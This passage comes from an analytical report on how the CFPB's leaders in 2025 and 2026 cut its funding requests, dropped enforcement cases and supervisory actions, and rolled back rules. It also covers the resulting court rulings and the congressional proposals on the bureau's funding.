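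Paoletta was right that the statute names no minimum amount. But the director has to judge what is "reasonably necessary" for the bureau's legal duties, and zero is a plausible answer only while savings can pay for them. According to the Congressional Research Service, which counts only money the bureau had not yet committed, those savings fell from $350 million in April 2025 to $217 million in July and $115 million at the end of September. (Vought's higher figure in February may have included committed money.) The bureau's list of letters, *Funds transfer requests*, shows no request between February 2025 and January 2026.

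In October, Vought said he expected the bureau to close within two or three months, according to JD Supra. A court injunction already barred him from mass layoffs, and because the bureau had no savings, he could not plausibly tell the judge that it needed no money. He argued instead that the Fed had no money it could legally give the bureau. That argument came from companies the bureau was suing, after a different challenge to its funding failed at the Supreme Court.

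### The Supreme Court upholds the funding

In 2018 the Community Financial Services Association, a trade group for payday lenders, sued to overturn the bureau's 2017 rule on repeated withdrawals from borrowers' accounts. It argued, among other things, that the bureau's funding violated the Constitution's Appropriations Clause, which forbids the government to take money out of the Treasury except through "Appropriations made by Law". The lenders said the bureau did not meet this requirement because it chose its own budget every year, with no end date. A federal appeals court agreed in October 2022 and threw out the rule because the bureau had used unlawful funding to write it.

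The Supreme Court reversed that decision on 16 May 2024, by seven votes to two. Clarence Thomas, one of the Court's most conservative members, wrote the opinion. He concluded that an appropriation is simply a law that identifies a source of public money and the purposes officials may spend it on, and that the 2010 act did both. To support this, he noted that the English Parliament and the first Congresses often let officials decide how much to spend up to a limit, and that early customs officers and the post office were funded by money they collected themselves. Elena Kagan, joined by three other justices, added that Congress had used similarly flexible arrangements ever since.

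Samuel Alito dissented, joined by Neil Gorsuch. He thought the majority's definition meant the clause barely limited Congress, which could satisfy it by letting the executive branch forever draw as much as it liked from a named source. The government could find a precedent for each feature of the bureau's funding, but in his view no earlier agency had combined them. The bureau chose its own amount, drew it from another body that did not depend on appropriations, kept what it did not spend and never had to return to Congress for approval.

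Nine months after Alito worried that the agency could take money without Congress's agreement, Vought used the same freedom from Congress to refuse it. Thomas's opinion did not protect against this because the lenders' case was about whether the bureau could have the money, and nobody had asked whether its director had to request it.

### What "combined earnings" means

Five days after the ruling, Hal Scott, an emeritus professor at Harvard Law School, wrote in the *Wall Street Journal* that it was a "Pyrrhic" victory. He argued that the bureau could lawfully draw on the Fed's combined earnings, but that the Fed no longer had any.

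The Fed made a profit in every year from 1915 to 2021. It collects interest on its bonds, many of which it bought when rates were low, and pays interest on the money that banks keep with it. When it raised rates sharply in 2022 to fight inflation, it began to pay more than it received. In 2009, the last full year before Congress created the bureau, the Fed took in $57.9 billion more in interest than it paid out, but in 2024 it paid out about $68 billion more than it took in.

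Several companies the bureau was suing, including the owner of the payday lender Ace Cash Express, asked courts to dismiss their cases based on Scott's theory. The bureau, still under Chopra, replied that "earnings" meant all the money the Fed earned, before subtracting its costs. No court settled the point. Two judges decided they would not have to dismiss the cases even if the companies were right, and another rejected the argument in a single sentence.

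Under Vought, the bureau changed sides. It told the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel that it now agreed with the companies and asked for a formal opinion. The reply, on 7 November 2025, was the Office of Legal Counsel's *Whether the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau May Continue to Draw Funds* (2025). It concluded that combined earnings are profits, which it calculated by subtracting the Fed's interest expenses from its revenue. While the Fed had no profits, it could not fund the bureau. The main arguments from the company lawsuits and the opinion were these:

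| Point in dispute | Earnings means profit | Earnings means revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary meaning | Dictionaries define earnings as what remains of revenue after costs | Other definitions cover any money earned |
| Wording of other provisions | Congress wrote "revenues" elsewhere when it meant revenue | The Federal Reserve Act uses "net earnings" for what is left after costs, and the bureau's statute leaves out "net" |
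| What Congress wanted | If the money runs short, the director can report this to Congress, which can appropriate more | After a financial crisis Congress wanted funding that would be stable |
| Practical effect | The bureau has to wait for an appropriation while the Fed loses money | A profit test would be hard to run, because the Fed passes on its surplus weekly and the bureau draws money quarterly |

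People use "earnings" in both senses, so the wording alone does not settle the question. The law's purpose is a better guide. Congress wanted to free the bureau from annual appropriations, and it is hard to believe that it also meant to make the bureau ask Congress for money whenever interest rates rose quickly. The Fed also kept paying the bureau throughout its own losses from 2022 until Vought stopped requesting money.

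The Office of Legal Counsel stressed that the bureau could still ask Congress for money. Vought wrote to the president and the appropriations committees to warn them that the bureau's funds would soon run out, but JD Supra reported that he did not request any money. Congress has never appropriated money for the bureau.

### Three judges order the bureau to ask

Judge Amy Berman Jackson, of the federal trial court in Washington, was the first to rule on the new theory. She had issued the injunction against layoffs, in a case brought by the bureau's staff union, the National Treasury Employees Union. On 30 December 2025 she held that "combined earnings" means revenue and that the bureau could not use the Fed's losses as a reason to stop requesting money. According to Alan Kaplinsky's *District Court Refuses To Modify Preliminary Injunction Against CFPB* (2026), she relied on dictionaries and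 the bureau's own 2024 arguments. She also cited Jerome Powell, then the Fed's chair, who had told Congress that the Fed had looked at the question carefully and had to pay even when it was losing money. ConsumerAffairs' *Signs of life at comatose consumer watchdog agency* reports that she thought the administration was using the theory to get around her injunction.

In *Why Judge Jackson Is Wrong*, Kaplinsky (2026), a lawyer at Ballard Spahr who writes for the financial industry, argues that an agency's past practice cannot override the limits in a statute, especially since the Supreme Court told judges in 2024 to stop deferring to agencies' readings of the law. He also argues that funding the bureau from revenue revives the constitutional problem under the Appropriations Clause. His point about deference is fair, but it applies just as much to the Office of Legal Counsel's opinion, which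 is also the executive branch's reading of the law. The constitutional point is weaker, because the Supreme Court upheld the funding in 2024, when the Fed was already losing money.

Two other lawsuits asked for an order that would not depend on the layoffs case. In California, three groups that campaign for fair lending, led by Rise Economy, sued Vought. Judge Edward Davila ruled for them in March 2026. He called the profit reading arbitrary and contrary to law, and issued an order with no end date requiring the bureau to keep requesting the money it reasonably needed. Kaplinsky predicted in Federal News Network's *A court decision has strengthened the CFPB's footing* (2026) that the administration would not appeal. It appealed within weeks, as Ballard Spahr's *CFPB Surprisingly Appeals Judge Davila's Funding Decision to the Ninth Circuit* (2026) reported, and the appeal was apparently still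 undecided in early December.

The other lawsuit came from 21 states and the District of Columbia, which sued in Oregon in December 2025. They argued that they needed a working bureau because it passes consumers' complaints on to them. Judge Ann Aiken ruled in their favour on 25 September 2026. She noted that the Office of Legal Counsel had subtracted only the Fed's interest expenses and ignored its other costs, according to the National Law Review's *Third District Court Rejects OLC's Interpretation of CFPB Funding Statute*. This weakens the Office's argument, which rests on the ordinary meaning of profit, because a business has to subtract other costs, such as payroll, to work out its profit.

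Aiken also ruled that the director must request funding. The Fed "shall transfer" the amount the director determines, and she concluded that this implies a duty to determine an amount and request it. Her ruling was the first to find that Vought's refusal violated the Constitution's separation of powers, according to Legal 500's *Court Vacates CFPB Director's Bid To Zero Out Funds* (2026). The order applies to Paoletta, who had replaced Vought by the time of the ruling, according to the Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Ellison wins lawsuit requiring CFPB be fully funded* (2026).

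The dispute may matter less in future. The Fed's regional banks may have returned to profit at the end of 2025, according to a Ballard Spahr analysis that PYMNTS reported. The union had also told Jackson this, but she did not need to check because the losses made no difference under her reading of the law. If the profits last, the bureau could probably draw money under either definition until the Fed has another run of losses.

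### What the bureau received in 2026

Ten days after Jackson's ruling, Vought gave in and asked the Fed for $145 million, though he made clear that he disagreed with her. The Fed paid four days later and paid his next two requests within days.

| Fiscal quarter | Months covered | Head of the bureau | Request |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025, first | Oct–Dec 2024 | Chopra | $248.9 million |
| 2025, second | Jan–Mar 2025 | Chopra | About $245 million |
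| 2025, third | Apr–Jun 2025 | Vought | $0 |
| 2025, fourth | Jul–Sep 2025 | Vought | None made |
| 2026, first | Oct–Dec 2025 | Vought | None made |
| 2026, second | Jan–Mar 2026 | Vought | $145 million |
| 2026, third | Apr–Jun 2026 | Vought | $75.8 million |
| 2026, fourth | Jul–Sep 2026 | Vought | $51.7 million |

Vought's requests for fiscal 2026 total $272.5 million, about 37 percent of what the bureau received in 2024 and well under the new cap of $467 million. Congress's cut therefore did not limit the bureau's budget in fiscal 2026, but it will limit a future director who wants to rebuild the bureau.

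Vought's last request shows that the court orders had barely changed his view of how much money the bureau needed. In *Funds Transfer Request, FY 2026 Quarter 4*, Vought (2026) told the Fed's new chair, Kevin Warsh, that he needed $51.7 million to comply with Jackson's injunction. He added that this did "not reflect the amount that I believe to be reasonably necessary", because he thought the bureau could do its legal duties with much less. His March letter included the same disclaimer, according to Orrick's *CFPB submits $75.8M budget request to Fed for third quarter 2026* (2026).

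The judges stopped Vought from requesting no money, but they left the amount to him. Some of the fall from $145 million to $51.7 million probably reflects a smaller payroll, since employees were leaving throughout this period. A court that wanted to challenge the figure would have to decide how many examiners and lawyers the bureau needs, and judges are usually reluctant to do that. The public can at least follow the requests now, because a spending law for fiscal 2026 requires the bureau to post them on its website and report them to committees in Congress.

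### The proposal for annual appropriations

Some Republicans want to end the bureau's Fed funding. On 16 September 2026 the House Financial Services Committee voted 28 to 21, along party lines, to approve H.R. 10184, the Consumer Financial Protection Accountability and Reform Act. The bill, from Andy Barr of Kentucky, would make the bureau ask Congress for its budget each year and stop it from carrying unspent money into the next, according to Mondaq's *House Financial Services Committee Approves Proposed CFPB Reform Bill*. This would prevent a future director from building up a reserve or using one to run the bureau.

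Besides changing the budget, the bill would raise the threshold for the bureau to examine a bank from $10 billion in assets to $30 billion, and larger banks could choose to have their main banking regulator examine them instead. The White House budget office would review the bureau's existing rules. If it found that a major rule did not show net benefits, the bureau would have a year to correct it, and neither federal nor state agencies could enforce the part at fault during that time, the National Law Review reported.

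Barr argues for the bill on the grounds that the bureau has operated with "vague rules, limited accountability" and has changed the law after the fact through enforcement actions. The general argument for funding an agency through appropriations is that legislators can move money between its tasks, or forbid spending on some of them, without rewriting its founding law. In July, shortly before he left, Vought told a House panel that the bureau should not "exist in its current form" and urged the panel to restrict its funding and powers further, according to Law360's *'Bind Our Agency'*. He had already shown how far an acting director could cut the budget alone, but a later director could reverse those cuts, and a new law would be harder to reverse.

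Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat, replied that Congress had chosen the Fed funding deliberately. Sylvia Garcia, a Texas Democrat, called the bill an attempt to eliminate the agency. Both had reason to worry, because a hostile majority could refuse to fund the bureau, and even a friendly one would have to approve its funding every year.

Still, annual appropriations would have one advantage over the Fed funding for the bureau's supporters, because Congress could specify an amount and its purpose. A director who left the money unspent would then find it much harder to use Paoletta's argument that the law sets only a ceiling. The protection would be incomplete, because in 2025 the administration also withheld foreign aid that Congress had appropriated.

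The bill is very unlikely to become law in this Congress. It would need 60 votes in the Senate, and the session ends in December. After that, Barr's party loses control of both chambers. If the bill passed before then, Democrats would write the first drafts of the bureau's budget, but they would still need Trump's signature or enough votes to override his veto.

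## Redirecting examinations and enforcement

Whoever runs the bureau also decides which companies it examines, investigates and sues, and this is the quickest part of its work to change. A new rule normally requires a public proposal and a comment period, and mass layoffs follow a formal procedure, but dropping a lawsuit can take one short filing. The bureau sued Capital One on 14 January 2025 over the interest it paid savers. On 27 February, the bureau filed a notice of dismissal, and the court closed the case the same day.

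The law gives opponents of such decisions few grounds to challenge them. Dodd-Frank sets no minimum number of examinations or investigations, as the inspector general for the Fed and the CFPB noted in *Impacts of Certain CFPB Workforce and Contract Actions on Agency Operations* (2026). A judge can check whether the bureau has a toll-free number for complaints, which the law requires, but has no similar standard for whether it examines enough lenders. In *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985), the Supreme Court held that courts should presume they cannot review an agency's decision not to enforce a law. Such decisions depend on the strength of the evidence, the chance of winning and what else the staff could be doing, and an agency usually knows more about these than a judge. Congress can overcome the presumption by specifying when an agency must act, but Dodd-Frank mostly leaves that to the director.

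### Mulvaney's memo

On 23 January 2018, two months after taking over, Mulvaney wrote to the staff about how their work would change (*To Everybody from the Acting Director*, Mulvaney 2018). He said that the law did not allow him to shut the bureau and that he would keep enforcing consumer protection law. But he objected to an interview in which Cordray had described the bureau as a "new cop on the beat" that pushed the envelope, and he told the staff that this approach was over.

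Mulvaney argued that when the bureau loses a case, its lawyers move on to the next one, but the company cannot recover the time, money and reputation it lost. If a long investigation puts the company out of business, its employees lose their jobs. He therefore wanted the bureau to treat forceful action as a last resort and to concentrate on "quantifiable and unavoidable harm to the consumer". He also opposed what critics call regulation by enforcement, in which companies learn their obligations from lawsuits instead of formal rules.

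Under Mulvaney, complaint data would help set the bureau's priorities. He noted that almost a third of the complaints in 2016 were about debt collection, but only 2 percent were about payday loans and 0.9 percent about prepaid cards. These shares are a poor guide to harm. Far fewer people take out payday loans than have a debt in collection, so there may be a high rate of harm among payday borrowers even if their share of complaints is small. People who don't know that a fee is illegal also have little reason to complain about it.

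The law firm Davis Polk welcomed the memo in *The CFPB and the Rule of Law* (2018), praising Mulvaney's commitment to the rule of law as a limit on agency discretion. Companies could learn from the memo what to expect from Mulvaney, but it did not bind him or his successors. He was using the same discretion as Cordray, but to bring fewer cases.

Mulvaney also reorganised the fair lending office, which handled discrimination cases and had only the powers the director gave it. In January 2018, he announced that he would move the office out of the division that examined and sued companies and into the director's own office, saying this would avoid duplicated work. When the bureau finished the move a year later, the office had 10 of its 38 posts left, according to Mondaq's *GAO Issues Report Finding That CFPB Needs To Assess The Impact*. The other 28 went to general enforcement and supervision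 teams. General enforcement lawyers took over discrimination cases from specialists, and the office lost its role in choosing which lenders to examine. It kept outreach, education and the annual report to Congress.

The bureau could therefore still bring discrimination cases, and it still had the office the law required. In 2021 the Government Accountability Office (GAO) found that the bureau needed to assess how the change had affected its fair lending work.

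The bureau probably kept bringing new cases under Mulvaney, though more selectively. It historically began between 8 and 56 enforcement cases a year, according to GAO's *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau* (1 December 2026). If that range includes 2018, the bureau began at least eight cases under Mulvaney that year. After its new leaders set their priorities in 2025, it began one case in about a year and a half.

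### The priorities of April 2025

In February 2025 the new leaders stopped most casework before they had announced any priorities. On 3 February Bessent halted enforcement and litigation unless he approved the work or the law required it, and five days later Vought did the same for examinations and investigations. The Federal Reserve OIG found that staff paused 274 examinations and 80 investigations. Victoria Dorfman, the bureau's general counsel, later said Vought's team needed the pause to review what the bureau was doing, according to National Law Review's *Inspector General Releases Report on Impact of CFPB Cutbacks*.

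Mark Paoletta, then the bureau's chief legal officer, sent staff the new priorities in a memo on 16 April. He wanted to halve the number of examinations and other supervisory reviews. He also wanted 70 percent of the supervision division's attention on banks and credit unions and 30 percent on nonbanks. In 2024 the split had been about 58 to 42, based on the OIG's count of examinations and monitoring reviews.

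The memo put service members, veterans and their families first, and told staff to concentrate on fraud with identifiable victims and measurable losses. Its other priorities included mortgages, errors in credit reports, debt collection and fraudulent fees. The bureau would give less attention to student loans, medical debt, money transfers abroad, digital payments and lending between individuals, according to Consumer Reports' *CFPB on “life support” one year after it was targeted for shutdown* (2026).

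Paoletta's test of measurable harm resembles Mulvaney's, but Mulvaney had not set a target for reducing examinations. The shift towards banks fits poorly with the memo's aim of not duplicating other regulators' work. Banks already have federal examiners who check their finances, but many nonbanks have no federal examiner except the CFPB. The bureau planned to leave more companies to states with "ample authority" over them. GAO found that the bureau had not defined this phrase or identified the companies, and that it had stopped taking part in joint examinations with states.

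### Examinations

Under the new priorities, the bureau reviewed 80 open examinations and closed 66 of them by the end of 2025, according to CFPB's *Semi-Annual Report of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau*, which covers October 2024 to December 2025. That 82.5 percent closure rate is probably the source of GAO's figure of 83 percent. Neither figure covers all 274 examinations that staff had paused in February. Some of those may have ended before the review began, so the new leaders may have stopped more than 66 examinations.

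The bureau also closed 1,477 of its 1,946 outstanding "supervisory actions", which are instructions to a company to fix a problem and, where necessary, repay customers. Some dated from 2012. The CFPB does not give separate totals for actions closed because the company had fixed the problem and those closed because the problem no longer matched the bureau's priorities. According to ConsumerAffairs' *Consumer watchdog CFPB clearing remaining cases prior to expected mass firings*, Bloomberg reported in August 2025 that staff were often closing these matters without checking whether the company had fixed the problem, and that employees called the paperwork "death memos". In letters, the bureau told companies that its earlier findings were void. Because supervision is confidential, customers who might have been owed money would not have known.

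The bureau completed 200 examinations in 2024, according to the Federal Reserve OIG. It planned 64 for 2026 and did not expect to begin them until May. By January 2026 it had not resumed any of the routine monitoring it used to do between examinations. Spending on employee travel, much of it presumably for visits to companies, fell from about $500,000 a month before the pause to about $2,500 a month between March and September 2025.

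The bureau also changed how it examines companies. It used to send about eight examiners to a company for eight weeks. It now plans smaller teams and shorter visits, limited to particular products and questions. Examiners must first read a "Humility Pledge" to the company. Narrower examinations could be more efficient if the bureau chose well where to look. Outsiders would find it hard to judge whether it had, because the bureau did not answer GAO's questions about trends in supervision.

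### Lawsuits

The bureau had 34 public enforcement cases under way on 30 January 2025, according to Mondaq's *GAO Issues Initial Report Addressing CFPB Reorganization And Downsizing Efforts*. By the end of May it had dropped 19 of them. Besides Capital One, the defendants included the company that runs Zelle and three of the largest US banks, which the bureau had accused of failing to protect customers from fraud. It also dropped cases against the credit reporting company TransUnion, Walmart and the payday lender Ace Cash Express.

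A later director can reverse a budget request or restart examinations, but cannot revive most of these cases. By August 2025 the bureau had dismissed 17 of them, 16 "with prejudice", which means it cannot bring the same claims again. States can still sue under their own laws, and New York brought similar cases against Capital One and Zelle's operator.

The bureau did continue some cases. It defended a judgment ordering the online lender CashCall to pay $134 million in refunds, and the Supreme Court declined to review the judgment in March 2026. It also settled two cases about illegal loans to service members. The pawnshop company FirstCash agreed to set aside $5 million for customers and pay a $4 million fine, and the lending app MoneyLion agreed to repay $1.75 million.

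The bureau had little to replace the dropped cases with. It closed about 40 percent of its pending investigations in 2025, according to CFPB's *2025 Enforcement lookback*. The Federal Reserve OIG found that it opened only two new investigations between February 2025 and January 2026. Enforcement cases usually begin as investigations, so a new director who wanted to sue more companies would need time to build up investigations again.

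### Navy Federal and the orders the bureau ended

The bureau also ended settlements it had already won. The largest refund at stake was $80.2 million, which the bureau had ordered Navy Federal in November 2024 to return to its members. Because the bureau had issued this order itself instead of going to court, Dodd-Frank allowed it to cancel the order without a judge's approval. Vought did so on 1 July 2025 and waived any failure to comply. He gave no explanation, according to Nicodemus (2025).

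Navy Federal had paid its $15 million fine but had not refunded any of the $80.2 million, Popular Information reported. Its members therefore lost the refunds they were due under the order. The case met the April memo's main tests almost exactly, because the victims belonged to military families, the bureau could identify them, and it had calculated their losses. In May, the bureau had also cancelled an order that required Toyota's car finance company to pay $48 million in refunds, according to Popular Information.

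Ending or changing most of the other orders cost customers less. The bureau ended or changed 22 orders in 2025. Synchrony Bank, for example, had already provided at least $259 million to customers under a 2014 order, and Citibank had paid its refunds and a $24.5 million fine. For companies like these, the bureau mainly ended requirements to change their conduct or report on it. The bureau argued that monitoring old orders wasted its resources. That is plausible for an order from 2013, but less so for one against Apple that was 11 months old when the bureau ended it.

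The bureau had less freedom where a judge had approved a settlement. In March 2025 it asked a court to cancel its settlement with Townstone, a Chicago mortgage company it had accused of discrimination. The bureau claimed that it had lacked a factual basis for the investigation and had targeted the company for its speech. The judge refused in June.

In May, the bureau had already taken a different approach with Draper and Kramer, another mortgage company. The court order approving the company's settlement remained in force, but the bureau promised the company that it would neither check compliance nor enforce the settlement.

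### Why the counts differ

The bureau published another report on 27 October 2026, covering July 2025 to June 2026. In those 12 months, the bureau dropped one case, ended 16 orders, resolved nine cases and began one, according to the National Law Review (2026). By contrast, GAO found that the bureau had dismissed or withdrawn 57 percent of its enforcement cases. The advocacy groups Protect Borrowers, Consumer Federation of America, and Americans for Financial Reform Education Fund counted 23 dismissed cases by July 2026 (*CFPB Enforcement Actions Dismissed or Terminated Under Trump’s CFPB*, 2026).

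| Source | Period | Cases dropped | Orders ended or changed | New cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAO, January 2026 | Feb–Aug 2025 | 17 | Not given | Not given |
| CFPB, review of 2025 | Feb–Dec 2025 | 19 | 22 | Not given |
| Advocacy groups, July 2026 | To July 2026 | 23 | Not given | Not given |
| CFPB, October 2026 | July 2025–June 2026 | 1 | 16 | 1 |
| GAO, December 2026 | Since the new priorities | 57 percent | Not given | 1 |

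The different periods explain most of this. The bureau had dropped all 19 of its 2025 cases by the end of May, just before the period in the October report began. The one case in that report is probably the lawsuit against Colony Ridge, a Texas land developer, which the bureau dropped in February 2026. That would bring the total to 20 out of 35 cases, which matches GAO's 57 percent. GAO's earlier count of 17 probably leaves out two cases that New York continued after the bureau withdrew.

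The advocates may count some cases as dismissals that the bureau lists as ended orders. In each of two discrimination cases, for instance, the court ended the settlement and dismissed the lawsuit at the same time.

The counts of ended orders also overlap. Fifteen of the 16 in the October report also appear in the bureau's list for 2025, so the total is about 23, not the 38 that adding the counts would give. Both reports also include the closing of about 40 percent of investigations, and the two figures probably cover many of the same closures.

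Even an accurate count of cases gives a billion-dollar lawsuit the same weight as a small one. The bureau's only new case was against Synapse, a financial technology company that could not account for between $60 million and $90 million of customers' deposits. The fine was $1. Popular Information presents this as a sign of weak enforcement, but the fine may have been a way to get money to customers. In another 2025 case, the CFPB explained that a $1 penalty allowed it to compensate victims from a fund made up of other companies' fines.

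Counts of lawsuits also miss refunds that companies make without being sued. When customers of Bilt, a rewards and credit card company, had problems after the company changed banks, the bureau contacted Bilt directly and secured more than $250,000 for over 2,000 people, or roughly $125 each. Settling this way can get money to customers sooner, but the public learns less about what went wrong, as the National Law Review pointed out.

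Estimates of the money lost include a large claim that no court had decided. Democratic Senate staff put the cost of the dropped lawsuits and settlements at about $4 billion, according to Associated Press' *Trump administration’s changes to the CFPB cost Americans $19B* (2026), and Consumer Reports put it at more than $3 billion. About $2 billion of this is interest that the bureau accused Capital One of withholding, and the bureau could have lost that case or settled for less. The $80.2 million from Navy Federal is firmer because the bureau had already ordered the refund.

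### The bureau's reasons

The bureau told GAO that it had changed its priorities to reduce the burden on companies and respect the legal limits on its authority. In its own report to Congress, the bureau said the cases it dropped had expanded its mandate under earlier leaders. It promised to avoid "novel legal theories" and to stop basing lawsuits on its belief that customers had made the wrong choices.

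New leaders had good reason to review some of these cases. The bureau had filed six of the 20 between the November 2024 election and Trump's inauguration, when Chopra knew his successor would probably disagree with him. An election is also supposed to affect how an agency uses its discretion. However, the bureau's list of dropped cases includes the allegations and dates but no explanation of what was wrong with each case.

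The timing casts some doubt on the claim that the bureau dropped cases because they did not match its priorities. It had dropped 12 of the 19 by the time Paoletta sent his memo. The new leaders may have applied the same priorities before writing them down, but they dropped eight of those cases in eight days in February.

Not all the cases fit the description of overreach, either. The bureau sued the mortgage lender 1st Alliance on 15 January 2021, when Kraninger, Trump's own appointee, was director. It sued Vanderbilt Mortgage, which finances manufactured homes, under the Truth in Lending Act, and Rocket Homes under a law about the costs of buying a home. Neither of those two suits used the bureau's broad ban on unfair, deceptive or abusive practices, which gives a regulator the most room to invent a theory. A claim under a specific law can still stretch that law's meaning, but the bureau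 did not show that these did.

According to *Ranking Member Maxine Waters Leads First Democratic Hearing Since November’s Landslide Victory* (2026), a partisan press release from House Financial Services Committee Democrats, a separate inspector general's report in November 2026 found that the bureau's actions under Chopra followed its procedures and resembled its past activity. A Republican subcommittee chairman had requested the report. Even if that account is accurate, the finding answers the accusation that Chopra ran a rogue agency but doesn't settle whether his lawyers read the law too broadly. The bureau's explanation is more convincing as a preference for less enforcement than as a legal judgment about each case.

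### Discrimination and debanking

The new leaders also changed what the bureau treats as discrimination. Earlier directors had used disparate impact, the idea that a lending policy can be illegal if it harms one group more than others without a good enough reason, even if nobody intended the harm. In an April 2025 executive order, the president told agencies to stop using this idea as far as possible. The bureau closed the parts of its investigations that relied on disparate impact and now looks for intentional discrimination against identified victims.

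Lenders rarely admit that they intend to discriminate, so investigators have often relied on statistics about who gets loans and on what terms. The bureau will no longer bring a case that rests only on statistics or stray remarks. This lowers the risk of accusing a lender whose figures have an innocent explanation, but also makes concealed discrimination harder to find.

The bureau's examiners cited no fair lending violations between July 2025 and June 2026, according to the National Law Review. Most of their fair lending examinations were still at the planning stage. The law requires the bureau to refer lenders to the Justice Department when it has reason to believe they discriminate repeatedly, but it made no such referrals in 2025, the National Law Review reported. This requirement is one of the few limits Congress placed on the bureau's discretion over casework, but it applies only once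 the bureau has found evidence, and the bureau decides how thoroughly to look for it.

Meanwhile the bureau made "debanking" a priority. Debanking is when banks refuse or close accounts for reasons such as a customer's political or religious beliefs. Trump told regulators to address it in an executive order in August 2025. The bureau has searched complaints and examination records for signs of debanking, and has reviewed its examination manual to remove references to the risk that a customer might damage a bank's reputation. It also closed an investigation into Credova, which finances gun purchases, and called the investigation unconstitutional targeting.

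The bureau's promise to avoid novel legal theories may be hard to keep in debanking cases. The main federal law against discrimination in lending covers religion but not political opinion. To sue a bank for rejecting customers because of their politics, the bureau would probably have to argue that this was an unfair practice under Dodd-Frank, a broad reading like those made under Chopra that it has since criticised. It had not brought such a case by October 2026.

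## Undoing rules and guidance

A director can change which cases the bureau brings by sending a memo, but repealing a rule can take years. A rule binds companies much as a statute does, and it stays in force when the director leaves. Under the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, an agency normally has to follow the same steps to repeal a rule as it did to write it. It publishes a proposal, takes public comments, answers the important ones and issues a final decision with its reasons. People harmed by the repeal can sue, and a judge can cancel it if the agency's reasons were "arbitrary" or "capricious".

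The Supreme Court held in 2009 that an agency changing a policy must acknowledge the change and give good reasons for it, but does not have to prove that the new policy is better than the old one. If the new policy contradicts facts the agency found earlier, the agency must give a fuller explanation.

### The payday lending rule

In October 2017, the month before he resigned, Cordray issued a rule on payday loans and similar loans. Borrowers usually repay a payday loan in one sum when they next get paid. The payment part of the rule limited withdrawals from a borrower's account after two failed attempts. The underwriting part required lenders to check that a borrower could afford the loan, by verifying income and major debts and working out whether enough would remain for basic living costs. After three loans in quick succession, the borrower had to wait 30 days for another.

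The underwriting part was aimed at people who keep renewing their loans. In 2014 the bureau found that 36 percent of new payday borrowing ended without a renewal, but 15 percent turned into chains of ten or more loans. Those chains made up half of all outstanding loans. The bureau expected the affordability check to halve the number of payday loans and close more than 70 percent of lenders' shops, according to the Congressional Research Service's *CFPB Finalizes New Payday Lending Rule, Reversing Prior Regulation* (2020).

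| Step | Date | Time since previous step |
|---|---|---|
| Cordray issues the rule | October 2017 | – |
| Mulvaney announces that the bureau will reconsider it | 16 January 2018 | 3 months |
| The bureau proposes to repeal the underwriting part | 14 February 2019 | 13 months |
| Kraninger issues the repeal | 7 July 2020 | 17 months |
| The repeal takes effect | 20 October 2020 | 15 weeks |
| A court dismisses a challenge to the repeal | January 2022 | 15 months |
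| The payment part takes effect | 30 March 2025 | 38 months |

The repeal took 33 months from Mulvaney's announcement, and he had left before the bureau published its proposal. The proposal drew about 197,000 comments, according to CFPB's *Payday, Vehicle Title, and Certain High-Cost Installment Loans* (2020), the document that announced the repeal. Most supported payday lending or opposed regulation in general. About 29,000 comments favoured the repeal itself and 25,000 opposed it. A consumer group pointed out that many of the favourable comments told the same stories and repeated the same typing errors. The bureau replied that the group had not shown the comments were fake, and that it had to base its decision on the facts and the law anyway.

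Under Dodd-Frank, a practice is unfair only if it causes substantial harm that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and its benefits do not outweigh that harm. In 2017 the bureau concluded that borrowers could not reasonably avoid the harm from unaffordable loans. In 2020 it withdrew that conclusion and added that the benefits of the loans would outweigh the harm in any case.

The Congressional Research Service noted that both decisions relied on largely the same evidence, which was mixed. In one study, 60 percent of borrowers correctly predicted how long they would be in debt, but those who ended up in long chains of loans generally expected to get out sooner. A director can find plenty of reason for the rule by looking at the long chains, but little by looking mainly at the typical borrower. Having to give reasons slowed the bureau down but did not force it to find new facts.

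No court ruled on those reasons. In October 2020 Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, sued on behalf of the National Association for Latino Community Asset Builders, arguing that the repeal was arbitrary. By the time the bureau responded, Biden had taken office and Dave Uejio was acting director. Uejio still believed that lenders should check whether borrowers can repay, but he thought the bureau was legally obliged to answer the lawsuit. The bureau argued only that the court had no jurisdiction. The judge agreed, because the association's extra spending on educating its members about these loans was not the kind of injury that gives an organisation the right to sue, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *D.C. federal court dismisses NALCAB lawsuit* (2022).

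Lenders never had to follow the underwriting part, so borrowers never benefited from it, although the slow procedure for repeal kept it formally in place until 2020. Lenders were supposed to comply from August 2019, but in 2018 the bureau joined them in asking a Texas judge to suspend that date, and he did so that November. The bureau also postponed the date by issuing a rule, which took only four months from proposal to publication.

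### A rule the bureau does not enforce

Manatt's *CFPB Issues Final Rule on Small Dollar Lending* reports that Kraninger kept the payment part and re-approved it separately in July 2020 because of the *Seila Law* ruling. Lenders were already challenging it in the lawsuit that led to the Supreme Court's 2024 funding decision, and the courts delayed compliance while that case continued. The payment part took effect on 30 March 2025, almost seven and a half years after Cordray issued it. American Banker's *CFPB will not enforce payday lending rule* reported that lawsuits by payday lenders' trade groups caused most of the delay.

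Two days before that date, the bureau announced on its website that it would not "prioritize" enforcement or supervision over penalties and fines under the rule's payment provisions, and that it was considering a proposal to narrow the rule. In April it made a similar announcement about a registry of nonbank companies subject to certain court or agency orders.

The Consumer Federation of America (2025) called the payday notice an open invitation to break the law. It argued that the bureau should have asked for public comment first, and cited a 2015 ruling against President Obama's plan to protect some immigrant parents from deportation. The comparison is imperfect, because the immigration plan also made people eligible for work permits, whereas the bureau's notice described how it would use its own staff. Courts rarely review such choices. But the bureau headlined the notice "regulatory relief",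 which suggests it was offering lenders more than a lower priority.

The payment part of the payday rule is still law. A later director could begin enforcing it immediately, and Dodd-Frank lets state attorneys general enforce the bureau's rules too. Compliance therefore "remains critical" for lenders, according to National Law Review's *CFPB’s 2026 Regulatory Agenda Tees Up Long-Awaited NPRM* (2026). The bureau expected to propose changes as early as July 2026. In November, Legal 500's *Consumer Finance Regulatory And Litigation News And Trends* (2026) still listed the payday rule among those the bureau planned to reconsider.

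### Cancellation by Congress

Congress can cancel a recent rule much faster. Under the Congressional Review Act of 1996, an agency must send each new rule to Congress, which then has roughly 60 days in session to start cancelling it with a resolution. Senators cannot filibuster the resolution, so a simple majority in each chamber is enough. Once the president signs it, the rule has no effect, and the agency may not issue another that is "substantially the same" unless a new law allows it.

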